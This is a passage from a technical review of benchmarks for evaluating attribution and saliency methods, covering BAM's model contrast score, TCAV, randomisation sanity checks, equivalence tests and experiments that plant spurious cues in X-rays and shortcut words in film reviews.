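| 0.8 | 12.5% | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 95% | 93% | 2 |

Yang and Kim write that the drop "generally decreases as k increases". It stays between 14 and 21 points up to k = 0.6, then disappears, which looks more like a single step than a gradual decline. The correlation between k and the drop is strong, at −0.87, but this is almost no evidence of a gradual decline. A series with one constant value for the first six models and a lower one for the last four would have a correlation of −0.85.

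The differences within the first group are also too small to interpret. Yang and Kim kept 10% of the images for testing, so each set has about 1,000 test images, of which about 100 are bamboo forests. One percentage point is therefore about one photograph, and a drop of 18 points has a margin of error of at least seven points. The gap between the two groups is much larger than this margin.

The ten models form 45 pairs. In the 24 pairs that match one of the first six models with one of the last four, the dog clearly matters more to the model from the first six. The data don't establish which model relies on the dog more in the other 21 pairs, so an attribution method that gave the dog the same importance at k = 0.2 and k = 0.5 might be describing those models correctly.

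### Why the drop might disappear

A missing dog can also help identify the scene class, which complicates the order of importance. According to PyPI, the scene classes without dogs have no pasted object. At k = 0.1, a missing dog rules out only bamboo forest, but at k = 0.9 it rules out every class except the one without dogs.

A model that relied fully on this clue at k = 0.9 would assign every bamboo forest without a dog to the wrong class. The actual model classified 93% of them correctly, so it made little or no use of a perfect clue, much as the caption networks did with cabs.

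The argument from probabilities also stops favouring a low k when we consider all the images. The dog's presence or absence gives an average of −k log₂ k − (1 − k) log₂(1 − k) bits of information about the scene. This is 0.47 at k = 0.1, rises to 1 at k = 0.5 and falls to 0.47 at k = 0.9. The expectation that a rarer dog matters more therefore applies to images that contain the dog, not to the model's behaviour as a whole.

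The step may occur because the dog helps only with scenes that are easy to confuse. Suppose the model tends to mistake bamboo forests for one other kind of scene. The dog would then separate the two until the other scene also got dogs, whatever happened in the remaining classes. If that scene was the seventh to get dogs, the drop would disappear at k = 0.7. This is only a guess, but an experiment could test it by adding dogs to the classes in a different order, which should move the step.

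Measuring more classes would also help, since the caption experiment found different behaviour for cabs and cucumbers. The published accuracy drops are for bamboo forests, but the software package's PyPI page lists 200 images of dogs in bedrooms for comparing these models. The bedroom drops could follow a different pattern, particularly if some of the models never saw a dog in a bedroom during training.

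### From "common to every class" to "less important"

The ten models concern the importance of one feature across models. BAM also needs an order within a single model, in which a pasted object matters less to the scene model than the scene pixels it covers. Yang and Kim's argument for this can be broken into steps:

1. The object's presence carries no information about the scene label.
2. A model trained on these images will therefore rely little on the object.
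3. The model relies more on the scene pixels that the object covers.
4. A correct attribution method will therefore give the region a lower score when the object is there than when the original scene is.

The objects carry no information about the scene label by construction, because they are equally frequent in every scene. A dog that appeared in only half of the images in every class would be just as uninformative. Commonality doesn't capture this case, because it counts only features that appear in all the examples of a class.

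The data can encourage a model to rely little on the object but can't guarantee it. Training rewards correct answers, and relying on a dog that is unrelated to the scene doesn't make answers more accurate. But training also does little to remove a response to dogs that rarely changes an answer. The starting weights make such a response likely, because they come from a network that learned to distinguish more than a hundred dog breeds in ImageNet.

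*Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) similarly criticises benchmarks that build the right explanation into a dataset, for instance by adding an irrelevant object, citing Yang and Kim's work as an example. It argues that evaluations should examine whether a map reflects what the network does. This is a good objection to inferring a model's behaviour from the dataset alone, but it has less force against BAM's comparison between the object and scene models, because Yang and Kim tested the trained networks.

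For the scene model on its own, the tests support only a weaker version of the step. The objects don't help the model on average, since accuracy rises from 94.0% to 95.5% without them. But removing them also changes the model's confidence, so it may well be responding to them.

**More reliance on the covered pixels.** Here the evidence is thinner, because the test makes two changes at once. Removing a dog takes the dog away and brings back the bamboo behind it. The rise in confidence could come from either. Imagine that the scene model has the following confidence in "bamboo forest" for two images:

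| What fills the region | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Plain grey | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Original bamboo | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In both images, replacing the dog with bamboo raises the model's confidence by 0.10. In the first, the dog has no effect compared with grey and the bamboo accounts for the whole increase, as Yang and Kim assume. In the second, the bamboo has no effect and the dog was lowering the model's confidence, so the dog influences the output more than the bamboo does.

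Adding the grey condition to BAM would help tell these cases apart. Grey is not perfectly neutral, since the scene model never saw grey patches in training, but the comparison would at least show how often the second case occurs. That case could be common, because many of the covered regions are probably patches of sky or wall that the model doesn't need. The scene model classifies 94.0% of the images correctly even with the object in place.

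Whether a correct method gives the dog a lower score than the bamboo depends on what the score measures. If it measures support for the predicted class, the dog in the second image should get −0.10 and the bamboo 0, so the expected order holds in both images. If it measures the size of the influence regardless of direction, the dog should score higher than the bamboo in the second image, and this correct answer would count as a false positive.

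Yang and Kim keep only the positive attributions, which suits the first reading. This works for methods whose signs indicate support or opposition, but a plain gradient is positive wherever brightening a pixel would raise the class score. If a dark dog lowered the class score and brightening it made it blend into the background, its pixels would have positive gradients. Keeping only the positive values would then give the dog a high attribution even though it counts against the prediction.

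Even if all the steps hold on average, they may fail for a particular image. The accuracy figures combine cases as different as a small dog in front of an empty sky and a large dog in front of the only bamboo in view.

### More direct control

BAM's designers control the models only through the images and labels. Other benchmarks control the model more directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes models made by compiling a simple program into a network's weights, so that the network carries out exactly that program. It also describes training that pushes an ordinary network towards an explanation chosen in advance.

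Another option is to control which parts of the input can reach the output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) introduces a scheme called DiFull, which distinguishes features that could have influenced the output from those that could not. Any positive score for a feature that could not have influenced the output is an error, whatever the network learned. BAM does not provide that certainty about a pasted dog, because the scene model receives the dog's pixels and its architecture does not prevent it from using them.

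## Comparing one input across two models: the model contrast score

BAM's accuracy tests leave little doubt that objects matter more to the object model than to the scene model. The model contrast score (MCS) measures how strongly an attribution method reflects this difference. The tester runs the method on the same images with both models, then subtracts the pasted objects' average attribution under the scene model from their average under the object model.

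### Calculating the score

Let e(f, x) be the attribution map for model f and image x. A mask I_c marks the chosen region c, such as a dog, with a 1 for every pixel inside it and a 0 for every pixel outside. The region average is

g_c(f, x) = (1/Σ I_c) · Σ e(f, x) ⊙ I_c,

where ⊙ multiplies the map and the mask pixel by pixel. Dividing by the number of pixels in the region keeps a large dog from scoring higher merely because it is large. G_c(f, X) is the mean of g_c over the correctly classified images in X, and

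MCS = G_c(f₁, X) − G_c(f₂, X),

where f₁ is the model that needs the region more.

As an illustration, take an image with four pixels in which the top row is the region:

| | Map under f₁ | Map under f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1 |
| Bottom row | 0.2, 0.0 | 1.0, 0.6 |
| Region average | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The MCS is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. An edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using the model, would produce the same map for both models and score 0.

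Yang and Kim leave out misclassified images so that a model's mistakes don't count against the attribution method. Given the two models' accuracies, both must classify at least 85.1% of the composites correctly, so this removes few images.

### Why a difference?

A test that used only the scene model and required low scores for the objects would be simpler, but a method that gives every pixel a score of zero would pass it. Yang and Kim also point out that an average score of 0.3 for a region might mean "important" for one method and "unimportant" for another.

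Taking a difference solves the first problem, since a map of zeros has an MCS of 0. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) describes the MCS as a contrast between the two parts of the sensitivity axiom, which require a non-zero attribution for a feature that matters and a zero attribution for one that doesn't. A method has to do reasonably well on both to get a high MCS.

The subtraction only partly solves the second problem. It cancels a constant offset, such as 0.2 added to every pixel, but a method that doubles every value also doubles its MCS. Comparing methods therefore depends on rescaling the maps first, which has its own difficulties.

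A method could also get a high MCS on this pair of models by recognising what each class looks like, without using either model. For a dog in a bamboo forest, the object model's map explains the score for "dog", while the scene model's map explains the score for "bamboo forest". A segmentation program that receives the name of a class and colours in the matching part of the image would colour the dog for the first map and the bamboo for the second, so its MCS would be close to 1.

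### Results for the object and scene models

Yang and Kim calculated the score for seven methods on 10,000 images. TCAV and Grad-CAM scored well above the others, and the plain gradient scored low. Most of the maps changed in the right direction between the two models, but Yang and Kim found it hard to rank the methods by eye.

They also calculated a baseline for each method by replacing the object's mask with a random one. This helps detect a method that produces brighter maps for the object model everywhere, because the random region would then show the same contrast as the object. Separately, they varied the size and position of the objects and found the scores robust to both.

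### TCAV's first place

TCAV doesn't produce a map, so its MCS is the difference between two TCAV scores. To find the "dog" direction in a layer, Yang and Kim used 100 images with a pasted dog and 100 scenes without one. They repeated this for several layers of each network, discarded the layers where the score failed a significance test, and averaged the scores from the rest.

Schrouff and colleagues, who include Been Kim, note that a relevant concept should have a TCAV score of 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5, since a small step towards an irrelevant concept should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. The ideal MCS for TCAV is therefore 0.5. An MCS of 1 would require a TCAV score of 0 under the scene model, meaning that a step towards "dog" lowered the class score in every image. Yang and Kim's rule that a higher MCS is better therefore doesn't hold for TCAV, the method that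 came first.

In practice, irrelevant concepts rarely scored 0.5. When Schrouff and colleagues relearned the concept directions from resampled images, these scores tended to be near 0 or 1, and could flip from one to the other. They saw this both on BAM and on simpler images of coloured bars. One network learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones with 100% test accuracy, in data where colour was unrelated to orientation, but TCAV still gave colour a significant score in two of the network's three layers.

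The TCAV score is the fraction of images in which a step towards a concept raises the class score, so it ignores the size of the rise. If a step towards "dog" raises the class score in every image, the TCAV score is 1 whether the rise is 0.001 or 10. In a layer where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, as in the last layer of many image networks, a step has the same effect on every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 unless the effect is exactly zero.

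Yang and Kim's own baseline also suggests this. In the first version of their paper, random directions gave TCAV an MCS of −0.3, when ideally the score would be near 0. Averaging over layers should reduce the flipping but clearly didn't remove it. TCAV's scores also measure a share of images, while the other methods' scores measure brightness in a map, so TCAV's lead over Grad-CAM is not good evidence that it describes the models more accurately.

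Schrouff and colleagues propose a replacement that applies integrated gradients to the layer's activations and averages the size of the effect along the concept direction. This method gave irrelevant concepts scores close to 0 on both datasets. They also made the MCS stricter for concepts by subtracting the highest score the concept gets for any class of the second model.

### Following the dog through ten models

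For a finer comparison, Yang and Kim calculated the MCS between each of the ten models trained with different values of k and the model at k = 1.0, where every scene has a dog. Both maps now explain the same scene class, so the segmentation program would produce the same map for all ten models and show no contrast.

The Pearson correlation between each method's ten scores and the ten accuracy drops was highest for TCAV, with Grad-CAM close behind. The other methods' maps changed much less from model to model. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed, and the edges of the dog stayed visible at every k.

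Unlike the MCS itself, a correlation isn't affected by the subtraction, because the second model is the same each time and all ten values fall by the same amount. Multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't affect it either. This removes the problem of methods with different scales, but a method whose region average moved only from 0.500 to 0.501 could still have a perfect correlation, so a reader needs both the correlation and the size of the change.

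The larger problem is that the accuracy drops fall into two groups, large up to k = 0.6 and close to zero after that. The correlations below are for three hypothetical methods.

| Attribution of the dog as k rises | Correlation with accuracy drop |
|---|---|
| Constant up to k = 0.6, then constant at a lower level | 0.97 |
| Falls by the same amount at every step | 0.87 |
| Rises evenly within each group, with all of the first six above all of the last four | 0.79 |

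The first method scores highest, although it gives the dog the same importance at k = 0.1 and k = 0.6. The second reproduces the graded order that Yang and Kim expected but scores lower. The third still reaches 0.79 despite contradicting that order in all 21 pairs of models from the same group. A high correlation therefore shows that a method separates the first six models from the last four, but it is little evidence of whether the method tracks a gradual decline.

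Small differences in correlation mean even less with only ten models. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.9 runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, so a result described as "close behind" could easily be a tie.

It would be more informative to count how many of the 24 pairs from different groups a method orders correctly. Guessing would get about 12 right.

### Does rescaling distort the contrast?

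Yang and Kim cap the highest 1% of a map's values before rescaling it. Without the cap, if one pixel scored 100 and no other pixel scored above 1, dividing by the maximum would reduce every other value to 0.01 or less.

Rescaling each map separately can still erase a contrast or create one. In these made-up maps, the region is again the top row, and a slash separates the rows:

| Map under f₁ | Map under f₂ | MCS before rescaling | MCS after rescaling |
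|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 / 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 / 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.4 / 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 / 0.8, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first pair, every pixel is half as important under f₂, and rescaling removes this difference completely. In the second pair, the region's attribution is the same under both models, but a pixel elsewhere gets a higher attribution, so the region looks dimmer after rescaling.

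The best reply is that raw values aren't reliably comparable between networks either. In the second pair, the region also drops from the strongest part of the map to the second strongest, so the new contrast reflects a real difference between the two models if we treat importance as relative to the rest of the image.

This reply works well for the object and scene models. Only the object is useful to the object model, so a correct map for that model should have its brightest pixels on the object, while the scene model's brightest pixels should usually be in the scene. The reply works less well for the ten dog models, which all still recognise most bamboo forests without the dog. The scene is therefore important to all of them, and the dog's rescaled attribution depends on how strongly each model responds to the bamboo.

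### Do coarse maps have an advantage?

Even after rescaling, different methods' maps can have very different typical values. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) built a larger version of BAM with 53 object classes and 100 scene classes. Many of the cut-out objects were unrecognisable fragments, so they used an object detector to filter them. Their results for ResNet-50 include contrastive excitation backpropagation, which passes a signal for the chosen class back to an intermediate layer and subtracts the signal for all the other classes.

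| Method | Object's average, object model | Object's average, scene model | MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 |
| Plain gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 |

Grad-CAM gave objects a higher average attribution under the scene model than the plain gradient gave them under the object model, even though only the object model needs them for its task. Li and colleagues therefore call Grad-CAM's high MCS unfair and propose a modified score based on the object region's share of the map's total attribution.

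Part of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from the shape of its maps. Its grid for ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 cells, so when it highlights an object, it tends to fill the whole region. A method that draws fine lines leaves most of the region dark. For example, if an object has 100 pixels and a map marks only the 20 along its outline, the region average can't exceed 0.2, even if the outline is exactly what the model uses. The score also ignores everything outside the region, so Grad-CAM isn't penalized when its highlighting extends into the background. A method could even assign 1 to every pixel for the object model and 0 to every pixel for the scene model and get a perfect MCS of 1. A reader could detect this only from the random-mask baseline, which would also be 1.

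Still, coarseness alone doesn't produce a high score. A blurred edge detector is coarse but would score 0, because its map doesn't depend on the model. Grad-CAM also came second in the correlation test, which ignores the size of the values. On VGG16, where Grad-CAM has a finer grid of 14 × 14 cells, Li and colleagues found that it still had the highest MCS, at 0.320. Grad-CAM probably does respond to the change of model, and the MCS probably exaggerates its lead over methods with finer maps.

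### Is a comparison between models enough?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues briefly criticise BAM for relying on comparisons across models instead of measuring intrinsic performance. Suppose a method gives the dog 1.0 under the object model and 0.5 under the scene model, where it gives the scene pixels only 0.3. The MCS is 0.5, the same as in the first example, even though the scene model's map wrongly ranks the dog above the scene. The criticism is serious because most people who use attribution methods have one model and one map, so a wrong ranking within that map is the error that matters to them.

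A related weakness is that nobody knows what MCS a perfect pixel-based method would get. If the object model recognises dogs by their ears, a correct map gives little attribution to the rest of the dog, so its average over the dog region is modest. We can therefore use the score to rank methods, but not to measure how far any of them is from being correct.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead use artificial images of birds made of separate parts. They remove one part at a time, such as a wing, and take the change in the model's output as that part's true importance. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the model has already seen. This method gives a numerical importance value for each part in a single model, which BAM doesn't provide.

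But intrinsic measures also depend on how the tester compares a map with the true importance. On black-and-white versions of the birds, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested six methods, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of an image. LIME came last on a measure of how closely its distribution of importance overlapped with the true one, but first on how well it separated important pixels from randomly chosen ones. The choice of measure affected the ranking as much as the choice of scale does in BAM.

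An intrinsic test also needs a single correct answer. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that a ground truth taken from a dataset can test whether an explanation is faithful only if the data allow exactly one valid rationale. For the object model, BAM meets this condition for whole regions, because the scene gives no information about the object's label, but not for individual pixels, because a dog's ears, legs and outline could each be enough to identify it. Yang and Kim's data therefore support the claim that the dog as a whole should score higher under one model than under the other, but they don't determine a correct value for each pixel.

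## Other pairs of models: randomised, equivalent and trained on a false cue

The object and scene models differ in a known way, but Yang and Kim had to build a dataset to train them. It takes much less work to pair any trained network with a copy that has random weights. The copy has learned nothing, so an attribution method that explains what the original learned should produce a different map for each.

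### Trained and randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested common attribution methods on such pairs. They replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with small random numbers and recomputed the maps, then repeated this for each layer below until no learned weights remained. This procedure, called cascading randomisation, took 17 steps on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. In separate runs, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

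They also compared a network trained on the real labels with one trained on labels shuffled among the images. The second network was large enough to memorise the shuffled labels, so it reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but it could only guess on new ones. If a method highlights the same part of a CT scan whether the network learned from real or shuffled diagnoses, its map doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

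Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity between two maps. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels, and they calculated it with both signed and absolute scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and pattern in small windows, and another measure compares the directions of edges. A real gradient map and random noise had an average similarity within 0.002 of zero on every measure, so a clearly positive value is not due to chance.

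The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. For one child's X-ray, guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate bone age and for one whose weights were all random.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

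The gradient map of an untrained network can show a recognisable outline of an object because of the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In an image of a bird against a uniform sky, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout the sky, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at the edge of the bird. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

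### Signs, black pixels and rescaling

In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that, at least for integrated gradients, the similarity came from how Adebayo and colleagues had processed the attribution maps.

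One problem was taking absolute values. If every weight in a linear model is 1 or −1, gradient times input gives each pixel's brightness with a plus or minus sign. Taking absolute values removes the signs and leaves an exact copy of the image, whichever weights are positive.

Black pixels also raised the correlation. They make up nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives them a score of zero in every network, and these shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1. Even two random positive maps have a correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their pixels is set to zero.

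When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, randomising the output layer lowered the correlation to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from the image, since multiplying the digits by random numbers gave maps with an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

They also objected to rescaling every map to the full range of brightness. The sum of the scores from integrated gradients approached zero as the network became random, but rescaling made the faint maps look as strong as the original map.

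Both sets of results can be right, because the scores from integrated gradients depend on the trained weights, but a user who sees only a rescaled picture without signs may be unable to tell. Sundararajan and Taly say that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy and that visualisation needs more work. Their objections also apply to the MCS, since Yang and Kim discard negative scores and rescale each map.

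### Does the choice of task decide the result?

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. If a random network also responds mainly to the digit, a correct method should highlight the digit for both networks, so similar maps would not be evidence against the method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to use only part of what is in the image.

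In one task, a network learned to recognise which digit images were missing their lower half. In another, each digit image also contained a rectangle, a circle or no added shape, and one network learned to name the shape and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. A third task paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. In all three tasks, guided backpropagation's maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random one. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's highlighted both photographs.

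The shape and digit networks closely resemble BAM's object and scene models. But in Li and colleagues' larger version of BAM, guided backpropagation produced only a small contrast between the two models. Yona and Greenfeld's examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what the model learned, but a few visibly different maps don't show that it responds strongly enough to be useful.

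Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it when the task is suitable. This seems right for a test that checks only whether a map changes. Their tasks also allow a stricter test, because the designer knows which object the trained network has to use.

### Why noise gets a good score

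Guided backpropagation does well in some other tests. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports a deletion test that replaced image patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all of which had beaten it in the randomisation test.

Binder and colleagues trace part of this conflict to the similarity measure. For the same window in maps A and B,

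SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is a map's mean in that window, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If a method returned fresh random noise for each network, the covariance would be about zero and SSIM would be close to its minimum. The randomisation test would therefore give a very good score to maps that contain no information. Gradients in networks with ReLUs resemble noise, so the plain gradient's success may be partly due to its speckle.

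The order of randomisation causes another problem. After the first few steps of the cascade, the network is a random function g applied to features φ(x) from lower layers that still have their learned weights. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever g is. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of VGG16, the outline of a fish stayed prominent in the maps and the surface of the lake stayed unimportant. A correct method should preserve this similarity between the maps before and after randomisation.

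Randomising a layer may not change the output much in networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a group of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the scores for its 1,000 classes still correlated significantly with the original scores.

These arguments explain why maps may stay similar early in the cascade, but they don't explain guided backpropagation's matching maps for the child's X-ray, because every weight in the second network was random. They do undermine the use of similarity scores to rank methods, which is Binder and colleagues' main point. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, likewise calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. However, as Yona and Greenfeld's digits show, a change is necessary only if the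 correct maps for the two networks differ.

Later versions of the test change the measurement or the order of randomisation. According to *Unifying VXAI*, Hedström and colleagues (2024) average the results over several noisy copies of each input to stabilise the explanations. Averaging should remove some of the speckle that improves a method's score when similarity is measured with SSIM. Randomising from the input layer upwards avoids leaving learned features beneath random layers.

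*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method for explaining the similarity a network assigns to two inputs, such as pictures of a bee and a fly. The test shuffles the network's weights from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. The new map had a correlation of 0.11 with the original when only the first layer was shuffled, and 0.92 when only the fourth was. Either the method is insensitive to the fourth layer or the network's output hardly depends on how that layer's weights are arranged. Also measuring how much the output changes would help to show which is true.

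### Pairs that should get the same map

In a randomisation test the map should change, whereas in an equivalence test, which uses two models that behave identically, it should stay the same. The implementation invariance axiom requires this, and Wang and colleagues suggest building two such models to check it.

Guided backpropagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, even when they have only one input. Suppose the first network computes ReLU(x) and the second uses two ReLU units to compute 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). At x = 1, the plain gradient is 1 for both. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signal to zero in the second network, so it gives the input a score of 1 in the first network and 2 in the second. A method can therefore fail because its scores change too little when a network loses everything it learned, or because they change when the function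 stays the same.

Kindermans and colleagues proposed a related test in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). They add a constant to every input and adjust the model to cancel its effect. The model's behaviour doesn't change, so *Unifying VXAI* treats any change in the explanation as unwanted sensitivity.

For example, the model 2x₁ + x₂ gives 5 for the input (1, 3). If we add 4 to both features, the input becomes (5, 7), and the new model 2x₁ + x₂ − 12 also gives 5.

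| Method | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 3) | (10, 7) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) in both | (2, 3) | (10, 7) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted to (4, 4) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

Gradient times input reverses the order of the two features, even though the shift could be as trivial as a change of temperature units from degrees Celsius to kelvin. Integrated gradients also reverses the order unless the user shifts the baseline too.

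This requirement is stricter than implementation invariance. The two linear models are different functions, since the first would give 17 for the input (5, 7). Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance but fails this requirement when the baseline is fixed. Its defenders could reasonably reply that the baseline represents missing information and so should move with the data, but gradient times input has no baseline that the user can move.

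Users often accept default settings. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an X-ray in which black pixels indicate a fracture. With the usual black baseline, integrated gradients would give those pixels a score of zero. A test with default settings shows what such a user would see, but testing what the method can do requires an adjusted baseline.

An equivalence test also has to allow for randomness, because methods such as SmoothGrad and LIME can return different maps for the same model. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) addresses this problem in measurements of a network's internal activations. One procedure uses random permutations to choose how many components to keep. The paper measures how often that number changes when the procedure is rerun on the same activations, and how often it changes when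 the weights are rewritten without changing the network's function. The number changed more often after rewriting in all 12 combinations of model and domain, with a median difference of 69 percentage points. A fair equivalence test of SmoothGrad would need the same comparison, with repeated runs on one network as the control.

### Planting a false cue in images

A false cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it, like the snow behind the wolves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such cues and compared models that used them with models that didn't. For the task of classifying bone age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every image in the pre-puberty class. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated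 the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They tested each model on images that lacked the cue and that the model assigned to other classes. They added the cue to these images and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. A model counted as using the cue if more than 85% of predictions switched. A "normal" model had to stay below 10% for every class and every cue. This test is stronger evidence of whether a model uses the cue than the training data alone, because it measures the cue's effect on the trained model.

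The study compares the two models' maps with each other and with an ideal map that highlights only the cue:

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | Cue model's map of an image with the cue, and the ideal map | The method finds a cue that the model uses |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Both models' maps of an image without the cue | Someone unaware of the cue gets no warning |
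| False alarm (FAM) | Both models' maps of an image with the cue | The normal model appears to use the cue |
| False alarm against ground truth (FAM-GT) | Normal model's map of an image with the cue, and the ideal map | The normal model appears to use the cue |

All of these measures use SSIM. These are the results for the hospital tag, with differences calculated from the published values:

| Method | Bone age: K-SSD | Bone age: FAM-GT | Difference | Dogs: K-SSD | Dogs: FAM-GT | Difference |
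|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can find a visible cue but also tend to highlight it when the model doesn't use it. The false-alarm values may exaggerate this tendency. The ideal map is blank except at the tag, and in any window where both maps are blank, every mean and variance in the SSIM formula is zero, so the formula reduces to (C₁/C₁)·(C₂/C₂) = 1. If the comparison covers the whole image, a map that highlights nothing would still get a high FAM-GT.

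The difference between K-SSD and FAM-GT is more informative because both use the same ideal map. For dogs, the difference is small for every method and negative for the plain gradient, whose map resembled the ideal one slightly more when the model didn't use the tag. Guided backpropagation has the largest difference for dogs and knees and almost the largest for bone age, even though it fails the randomisation test. SSIM still combines the tag and the rest of the image in one score, so comparing the average attribution inside the tag, as the MCS does for objects, would be clearer.

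The cause-for-concern measure tests whether an explanation is useful for finding an unknown cue, rather than whether it is correct. A correct map of an X-ray without a tag can't highlight the tag. On bone age, the plain gradient's CCM was 0.37, which is weak similarity by the study's rule of thumb, so the two models' maps did differ. But an engineer usually has only one of the models, and nothing in its map would lead them to look for a hospital tag. The blurred background was harder to find than the tag, and the attribution methods couldn't reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew about it.

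In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use. For models that relied on a false cue, the median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation, whether or not participants had been warned about such cues. Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV rejected these models, with a median rating of 2.

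*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown cues effectively. Its score also compares explanations from models with and without a cue, but is meant to apply to every type of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had to use a different comparison for TCAV than for maps.

### Planting a shortcut in text

Text offers tighter control, because a designer can add words that never occur in the original data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented words into film reviews and online comments and set the labels by a simple rule. In the simplest version, one word always means a positive label and another a negative one. In a harder version, these words determine the label only if a third word is also present. In the last version, the order of two words determines the label.

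They made each dataset 20% larger by adding such examples, then trained one model on the mixture and another on the original data. They tested both models on texts that all contained the shortcut and were labelled by the rule. The models trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7%, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. Those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance, so the rest of the text couldn't have supplied the answer.

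Unlike the MCS, the main measure, precision, is computed on a single model. It is the share of the shortcut's words that a method ranks at the top, counting only the top word for a one-word shortcut and the top two for a two-word shortcut. The second model is used only to verify the ground truth. The results are for long film reviews and two types of network: an LSTM, which reads the text in sequence, and BERT, a pretrained language model.

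| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

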